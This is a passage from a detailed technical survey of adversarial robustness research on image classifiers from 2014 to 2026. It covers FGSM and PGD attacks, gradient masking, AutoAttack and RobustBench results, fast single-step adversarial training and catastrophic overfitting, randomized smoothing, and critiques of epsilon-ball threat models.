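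If the inner maximum is low enough for some image, no perturbation in the box can change its label. Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness, not proof. To look for higher peaks, they started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five example images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly with no outliers, although the peaks were far apart in the box. The uneven peaks of the one-pixel curve therefore seem to have been atypical of their networks. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

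Their direct comparison of training methods used CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 out of 255. These are the accuracies of the wider of two networks:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classifies almost every FGSM image correctly but gets every PGD image wrong, slightly worse than the undefended network. It also classifies FGSM images better than clean ones, which is the sign of label leaking. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by eight points, but the network still classified nearly half the images correctly under the strongest attack in the table. PGD training needs a large network, because small ones could end up predicting the same class for every image.

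On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network still had 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 against an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. MNIST makes this robustness easier to achieve because its digits are nearly black and white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, got similar robustness without any adversarial training by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. Only 6% of an average digit's pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding removes most changes of up to 0.3. The PGD-trained network had learned to do much the same thing, with its first layer using 3 of its 32 filters, each as a simple threshold.

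### Gradient masking

Training on FGSM examples minimizes the loss at one corner of the box, and the network's own gradient determines which corner. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the network can reach a low loss there in two ways. It can become robust throughout the box, or its loss can bend sharply near the data, as on the one-pixel curve, so that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless corner. The second is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

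A perturbation computed on another network doesn't depend on the defended model's masked gradient, so transferred attacks are a good test for masking. Tramèr and colleagues used them on the Inception v3 model that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely class. The attacks below use the same kind of step, with ε = 16 out of 256, and the figures are error rates on ImageNet.

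| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Knowing the ordinary network's parameters greatly helps an attacker, but an attacker without access to the adversarially trained network does more damage to it using another network's gradients than an attacker with access does using its own.

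The random-step attack first moves each pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, then computes the gradient there and uses the remaining ε/2 for a sign step. It still needs only one gradient. On the one-pixel curve, the random step lands at 0.15 or −0.15, and from −0.15 the sign step reaches the error at −0.3. Against the trained network, this attack did better than two gradient steps (64.8% against 58.3%), so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the clean image.

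These gradients had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so they had not vanished. But they pointed in the wrong direction, and the cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and the one from an iterated attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Examples made on the trained network were also weak against other networks, so it had not merely memorised one kind of perturbation.

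In MNIST experiments with FGSM, Tramèr and colleagues prevented label leaking by training with the network's predicted label instead of the true one, but gradient masking still appeared. One network had 4.3% error under FGSM, up to 17.9% under FGSM examples transferred from other networks, and 40.6% when a random step preceded FGSM. Another network, which randomly dropped input pixels during training, showed no such gap.

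The random step does not always expose masking. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table kept 95.0% accuracy under a version of it. FGSM images transferred from an undefended network of the same design were again more effective, cutting the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%.

Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained couldn't weaken them by distorting its own loss. For an Inception ResNet v2, the worst error under a set of transferred attacks fell from 34.5% with single-step training to 27.0% with this method, compared with 20.2% on clean images. The network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences. Attackers with access could still fool models trained this way about as easily as before, using iterated attacks or the random step.

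### The defences of 2018

By 2018, researchers usually tested defences with iterated attacks, but many defences masked the gradients those attacks rely on. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially, staying within the perturbation limit set in each defence's own paper.

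Some defences put a step with no useful derivative in front of the classifier, such as a filter g meant to clean the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through g, but on the backward pass they computed the gradient as if g left the image unchanged. Since g(x) is close to x by design, the classifier's gradient at g(x) is a good enough substitute. Other defences were random, so each gradient reflected only one draw of the noise, and the attack averaged gradients over many draws. A third group ran the image through a long optimisation loop, where gradients vanish or explode. For these, the attack searched over a different set of variables that made the loop unnecessary.

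Four of the six fully broken defences ended at 0% accuracy, and the other two at 5% and 9%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers had proposed adding. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking:

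- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random sampling in the ε-ball finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- An attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Each symptom shows that the attack is failing, whatever the reason. The last symptom appears even when FGSM is used against the undefended Inception v3.

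### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Checking for these symptoms takes judgement, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could get their tests wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, then resumes from the best point so far. Users therefore don't have to choose a step size, which strongly affects how well ordinary PGD works. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so masking can't make it fail in the same way.

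AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and it lowered accuracy below the reported figure in all but two cases. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, with AutoAttack as the standard test. Some of its CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255, as they stood in April 2026:

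| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
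| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mądry and colleagues' result has held up, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy in almost nine years of new attacks. The leading defense correctly classifies nearly three in four images under attack, but it dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

MeanSparse shows the risk of relying on AutoAttack alone. It modifies the leading network after training, which seems to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points. But an attack that replaces the new operation's gradient, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, lowers the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, below the original's. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) nevertheless calls the modified network the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on its AutoAttack score. RobustBench's position is that AutoAttack and attacks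 adapted to a particular defence are complementary.

The leaderboard tests ImageNet models at half the ε, 4/255. Bunzel reports that its 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.12% on clean images. The ten most robust average 77.94% on clean images, about 13 points below the best ordinary classifier.

### Tests that are still unreliable

A standard attack is a useful test only if it is implemented correctly. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, giving each the same number of passes through the network. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined, over the whole range of ε. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, ART. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.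 A developer who tested a model with the weaker version would greatly overestimate its robustness.

Randomness can also still make a defense look stronger than it is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble that picks among varied networks at random. The ensemble kept about 65% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts because the attack didn't average over the random choice. The paper also reports strong masking in fully differentiable models, so the lack of an obviously broken component doesn't rule out masking.

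Automated checks can catch much of this. *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be from 64% to 100%. Its reference data also need checking. Its table of ten leading CIFAR-10 models includes one that RobustBench ranks nineteenth, and lists another at 64.58% robust accuracy, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

### Reading an FGSM result

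Anyone can verify that an FGSM attack succeeded by checking that the image is within ε of the original and that the classifier mislabels it. The error rate under FGSM is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under a stronger attack with the same ε.

A failed FGSM attack shows only that the one point it tried is not adversarial. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM tries one of them, chosen using a gradient that may be misleading. A network with high accuracy under FGSM can therefore have any level of robustness, from complete to none. The network with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM had 0.0% under PGD.

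According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), FGSM results matter mainly when the attack finds errors that multi-step attacks miss, which suggests masked gradients. Testing with FGSM alone can lead to absurd conclusions. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, even though an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey.

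## 2014 to 2026: training on single-step examples

A weak attack can still be useful for training if it is fast, because every image needs a new attack in each pass over the data. L-BFGS was far too slow for this, but FGSM adds only one extra gradient computation to each update.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after a sign step:

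J̃(θ, x, y) = ½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The equal weights were their first guess, and they tried no others. Each update recomputes the sign step, so the attacked images are always based on the network's current parameters. But the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the update doesn't account for how the attack will change with the new parameters.

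In logistic regression, the attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to the exponent in the loss. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss itself. But because the attack's term is inside the logarithm, its effect fades once the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty remains. A maxout network trained well on attacks with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on its first layer kept its training error above 5%.

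"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reported better accuracy on clean images as the main benefit of adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted under ordinary training and had 1.14% error. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, statistically indistinguishable from the best earlier result of 0.79%.

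Training on FGSM examples reduced the network's error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Attacked images made for an undefended network fooled it 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images made for the defended network itself. That is a symptom of gradient masking, but a gap of 1.7 points is weak evidence.

Two control networks were trained on digits with random noise instead. The one trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and the one trained with changes drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 had 90.4%. Noise with a mean of zero has an expected dot product of zero with any gradient, so it often has no effect and sometimes lowers the loss. A network could therefore train on noisy digits indefinitely without encountering a shift as large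 as the attack's.

### A random start

By 2018, researchers distrusted single-step training because Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had failed completely under PGD. PGD training worked but was slow. When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used their own hardware to time Mądry and colleagues' PGD training on CIFAR-10 for *Fast is better than free*, it took about 83 hours.

The "free" in that title refers to a 2019 method by Shafahi and colleagues, which uses one backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It takes full-size FGSM steps, yet its networks withstood PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that it starts each perturbation from the previous one instead of from zero, and guessed that any nonzero start would do. Their version is simpler:

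1. Change each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the network on the resulting image.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts and ε = 8/255. To speed up training, all the methods below used a learning rate that rises and then falls, and 16-bit arithmetic where possible.

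| Training method | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Same, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Same, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| "Free" | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. The speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. With them, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and the random-start method in 6.3, so using a single step made training less than three times as fast.

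Single-step training did make networks robust, at least where researchers could check robustness exactly. For small MNIST networks, a solver proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial perturbation within the ε = 0.1 box after single-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

### How the collapse happens

The two networks at 0.0% in the table became fairly robust during training, then suddenly lost all their robustness. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the training early kept robust accuracy at about 39% and 40%, but clean accuracy was then only 71%.

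Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point in its box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box. The collapse went like this:

1. For the first 22 epochs or so (passes over the training data), the loss was nearly linear in the box. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so training on the FGSM corner was almost as good as training on the worst point.
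2. Around epoch 23, gradient masking set in. The loss surface bent sharply, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.
3. The FGSM corner stopped being harmful. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
4. The network was now training on images that were about as easy as clean ones, and PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

Catastrophic overfitting happens within one epoch, so Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every few dozen batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Accuracy against PGD dropped only after that, within about 75 batches. A three-step version of PGD did not reveal the collapse at all, and accuracy against it rose to 86%.

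In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was high under an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply under a step of 2/255. The network had learned to resist steps of roughly the length used in training.

A very small part of a network can make the loss nonlinear near an input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't identify particular filters that caused the problem.

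Other papers describe the same event in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that a model learns to respond to.

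### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it spread the training images throughout the box instead of only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training did not need perturbations from inside the box.

Their own explanation was that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With α = 10/255, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that shorter step and early stopping reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was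 zero again.

They therefore penalised the bending directly. GradAlign adds this term to the training loss, where η is random noise in the box and λ sets the strength:

λ·(1 − cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)))

The penalty depends on gradients, so minimising it means differentiating gradients a second time, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. These are the accuracies under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, without early stopping:

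| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at the larger ε, so a second gradient is not a reliable cure.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a much cheaper remedy that is awkward for the short-perturbation explanation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full sign step of ε from there and doesn't clip the result back to the ε-ball. If the noise and the signs are unrelated, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 1.5ε, compared with 0.9ε for the random-start method. By the earlier reasoning, N-FGSM should collapse sooner. Instead it matched or beat GradAlign at a third of the cost.

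The noise is essential. With noise of up to ε, a sign step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface, but they leave the theory to others. Noise helps by keeping the sign step effective in training, since noise alone still gives no significant robustness against larger attacks, as in the 2014 controls.

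Whether a given run collapses depends partly on chance. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% robust accuracy from plain FGSM training and 0.1% with a random start. De Jorge and colleagues got the reverse, 0.08% from plain FGSM and 16.5% with a random start. Pan found that adding measurements to a training run changes its random numbers, and so changes which runs collapse.

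### Remedies of 2025 and 2026

SORA, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient used for the attack, p its signs and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. Along the direction p, the slope of the loss is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after the step. If it has halved, a quadratic curve would reach its peak after twice that distance. The general formula is

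α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

In a strict derivation, α₀ is the step just taken, but Teymourian and colleagues fix it at 0.02 and cap α* at 2ε. If the slope halves, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. They then draw each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*.

This adds almost no computation, because the parameter update already backpropagates from the attacked image and only has to continue one layer further to give g′. Since g′ is available too late for the current batch, SORA keeps a running average of the slope ratio and applies it to the next batch. The cosine between g and g′, called PertAlign, also serves as an early warning. In one run it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

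On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always chose the longest step allowed. Adapting the step mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM with its published settings had 1.9%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 18.6% and N-FGSM had 15.5%. SORA's clean accuracy was also higher, by ten points on PathMNIST and eight on ImageNet-100.

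In Teymourian and colleagues' ablation, most of the benefit came from the adaptive step, although they argue that variety in the perturbations is also important. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel cut it by only 0.2 points.

Pan's remedy reverses the collapse after it begins. Many training programs keep a running average of a network's parameters, and Pan found that this average stayed robust while the current parameters collapsed. Along a straight line from the average to the current parameters, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, although the collapsed networks were 69% to 77% less robust than the average. Gradient descent on that loss is therefore unlikely to restore their robustness.

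Pan checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the parameters to their average if accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best. The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the collapse was detected one epoch later and accuracy was 7.9%.

The reset needs a robust average to return to, and plain FGSM training doesn't provide one because its average drifts as well. Pan therefore combines the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked inputs. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it, though Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

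### The remaining gap to multi-step training

Published comparisons often differ in network, schedule and training data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods under one protocol, with small ResNets and no extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and includes a later result from Pan. LIET, a single-step method from 2025, removes label information during training to counter the kind of label leaking seen in 2016.

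| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 minutes |
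| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or exceed PGD training. Comparing them with the plain PGD row overstates their advantage, because the single-step methods all use averaged parameters and averaging alone improves PGD by six points on CIFAR-10. Compared with averaged PGD, N-FGSM is still about one to three points behind, LIET is within half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Pan's method is level or slightly ahead. But Pan's method needed its penalties tuned separately for different datasets, and it takes more than half as long as PGD training.

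These results cover only ε = 8/255 and small networks. In 2020, GradAlign was more than four points behind ten-step PGD at ε = 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that the gap between N-FGSM and PGD training also widened as ε grew.

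## 2014 to 2026: the epsilon-ball as a model of the attacker

Most of the tests so far assume an attacker who starts from a given image and stays within ε of it. Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified this limit by the limited precision of digital images. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If a perturbation changes every pixel by less than that, a classifier should not change its answer, because the camera or the file could not have recorded the difference. By this argument, ε should be below about 0.004.

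### Where the usual radii come from

The sensor argument roughly fits the panda image, which changes by one grey level, but not the MNIST experiments of 2014, where ε = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. A footnote in the same paper gives a different justification for MNIST. The digits are almost purely black and white, so each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", and a classifier should handle changes within a range of width 0.5. People can still read the attacked digits. This justification relies on human readers instead of sensors, and it works only for nearly binary images.

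The radii that Mądry and colleagues used, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, became standard, and RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. The sensor argument doesn't justify changes as large as four or eight grey levels, and the ink argument doesn't apply to photographs because they aren't binary. These radii rest on the assumption that people see the same object before and after the attack.

That is a weaker condition than invisibility. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to spot perturbed images. The survey's instructions used ε = 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image and 1/255 as the example of one that might be hard to detect.

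### One box, three distances

A corner of the max-norm box is ε√d from the clean image in ℓ2 distance and εd in ℓ1 distance, where d is the number of input values.

| Dataset | Input values | ε | ℓ2 distance to a corner | ℓ1 distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

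An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 is just large enough to contain the CIFAR-10 box, but it also contains images outside the box, including ones in which three input values change from 0 to 1.

In his lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) used the distances between real digits to argue for the max norm. He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. Among the rest, the closest two images of different digits under ℓ1 were a 7 and a 9. They were 3.21 apart in ℓ2, and in the max norm they were 0.996 apart, almost the largest distance possible. An ℓ2 limit of 3.21 would let an attacker turn that 7 into that 9, but would forbid a full sign step at ε = 0.3, which has an ℓ2 length of 8.4 before clipping and usually leaves the digit readable.

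The max norm doesn't suit every task, and researchers who first attacked autoencoders found its box too tight.

### Rules, scores and proofs

Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the limit by subtracting the original image from the perturbed one and finding the largest difference. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that earlier work reporting near-zero robustness for a defence on CIFAR-100 had used perturbations well over the limit. With the limit enforced, the defence kept more than 20% accuracy in a preliminary test.

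A fixed ε also makes scores comparable, since researchers can test two models with the same attack at the same ε. Cinà and colleagues warn that the success rate is very sensitive to ε, so the same attack can do well at one value and poorly at another.

The third benefit is that a ball gives mathematicians something definite to prove, namely that no input within a certain distance gets a different label. Exact solvers can prove this for small networks, but by 2019 nobody had scaled them beyond about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it:

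1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and classify the result with an ordinary classifier f.
2. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of that label and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other.
4. The smoothed classifier's label is then constant within an ℓ2 distance of

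R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy images. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f's votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the f that would lose the most votes is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It still gives the original label a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). With two classes, that stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f. Since the bounds come from random samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set as low as desired.

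On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying larger radii substantially lowered accuracy on clean images, from 67% at 0.5 to 57% at 1.0 and 44% at 3.0.

These radii are much smaller when converted to the max norm. An ℓ2 ball contains a max-norm box only if the box's corners fit inside, so for a 224 × 224 photograph the radius is divided by 388. A radius of 0.5 then covers changes of a third of a grey level to every pixel, and 3.0 covers about two grey levels. Covering the 4/255 box would require a radius of 6.09. The ℓ2 guarantee also includes some larger changes to a few pixels that the box excludes. For example, a radius of 1.0 allows changes of 25 grey levels to 100 pixels.

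### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would actually attack a system this way. Goodfellow was one of the co-authors. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| The attacker's limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable | They found no compelling one |
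| The content must survive | Someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past cameras and guards |
| The input must carry a payload | Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run |
| None | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a visibly altered picture. The spammer doesn't start from a given message. Being hard to notice may help some attackers, but one who fails with a tiny change can make a larger change or start from a different input.

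Many papers motivate small perturbations by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind can blow signs over.

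They exempt some older work, including spam-filter research that limited how many words an attacker could change, because that limit had a realistic justification.

A good reply to part of this criticism is that an attacker with more freedom can do everything a restricted attacker can, so a model that fails inside the ball is also unsafe against attackers who can leave it. Robustness inside the ball is therefore a minimum requirement. But it usually reduces accuracy on clean images, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Their criticism is about claims of security, and they accept other reasons to study small perturbations.

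*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack of the kind they had in mind. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and calculates an object's distance from how far it shifts between them. On a repeating pattern, the software can match a stripe with the wrong one and so miscalculate the distance. The attack used such patterns to make obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were when viewed by a commercial camera, the ZED2. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving system. In simulation, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h.

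The attack requires no gradients, yet it also worked on deep-learning models that estimate depth. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and mentions that the stripes of a fence can cause the same error by accident. Black and white stripes can change pixels by much of their full range, so a guarantee at 8/255 would not cover them. These models output a distance instead of a label, and whether an error of two metres matters depends on what the car does next.

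### Near in pixels, far apart to the eye

Even if an attacker needs the image to look the same, a norm is a suitable constraint only if it measures resemblance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that Lp-norms fail to do this, because images that are close in norm can look different and images that look alike can be far apart in norm.

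Images can look alike and still be far apart in pixel values. Sharif and colleagues describe two small photographs that fooled a network after a slight rotation and shift. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 input values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. These images are far outside any standard epsilon-ball. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against max-norm perturbations are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

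Images can also be close together and look different. Sharif and colleagues showed this in a study with 399 participants, who named the digit or object in each image. One group saw unaltered images and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third saw images about as close to the originals as those examples, but made to mislead people as well as the network. A team member drew the digits for this third group by hand, and an algorithm made the photographs as structurally different from the originals as the distance limit allowed.

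| Images and limit | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Attack also meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The MNIST result is striking, but the CIFAR-10 limits are loose. A max norm of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the benchmark's eight. Sharif and colleagues took the value from the 2014 paper, which applied it to preprocessed images on a different scale. They acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible at lower limits, so their study shows that a norm can fail, but not that it fails at 8/255.

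### When the correct label changes

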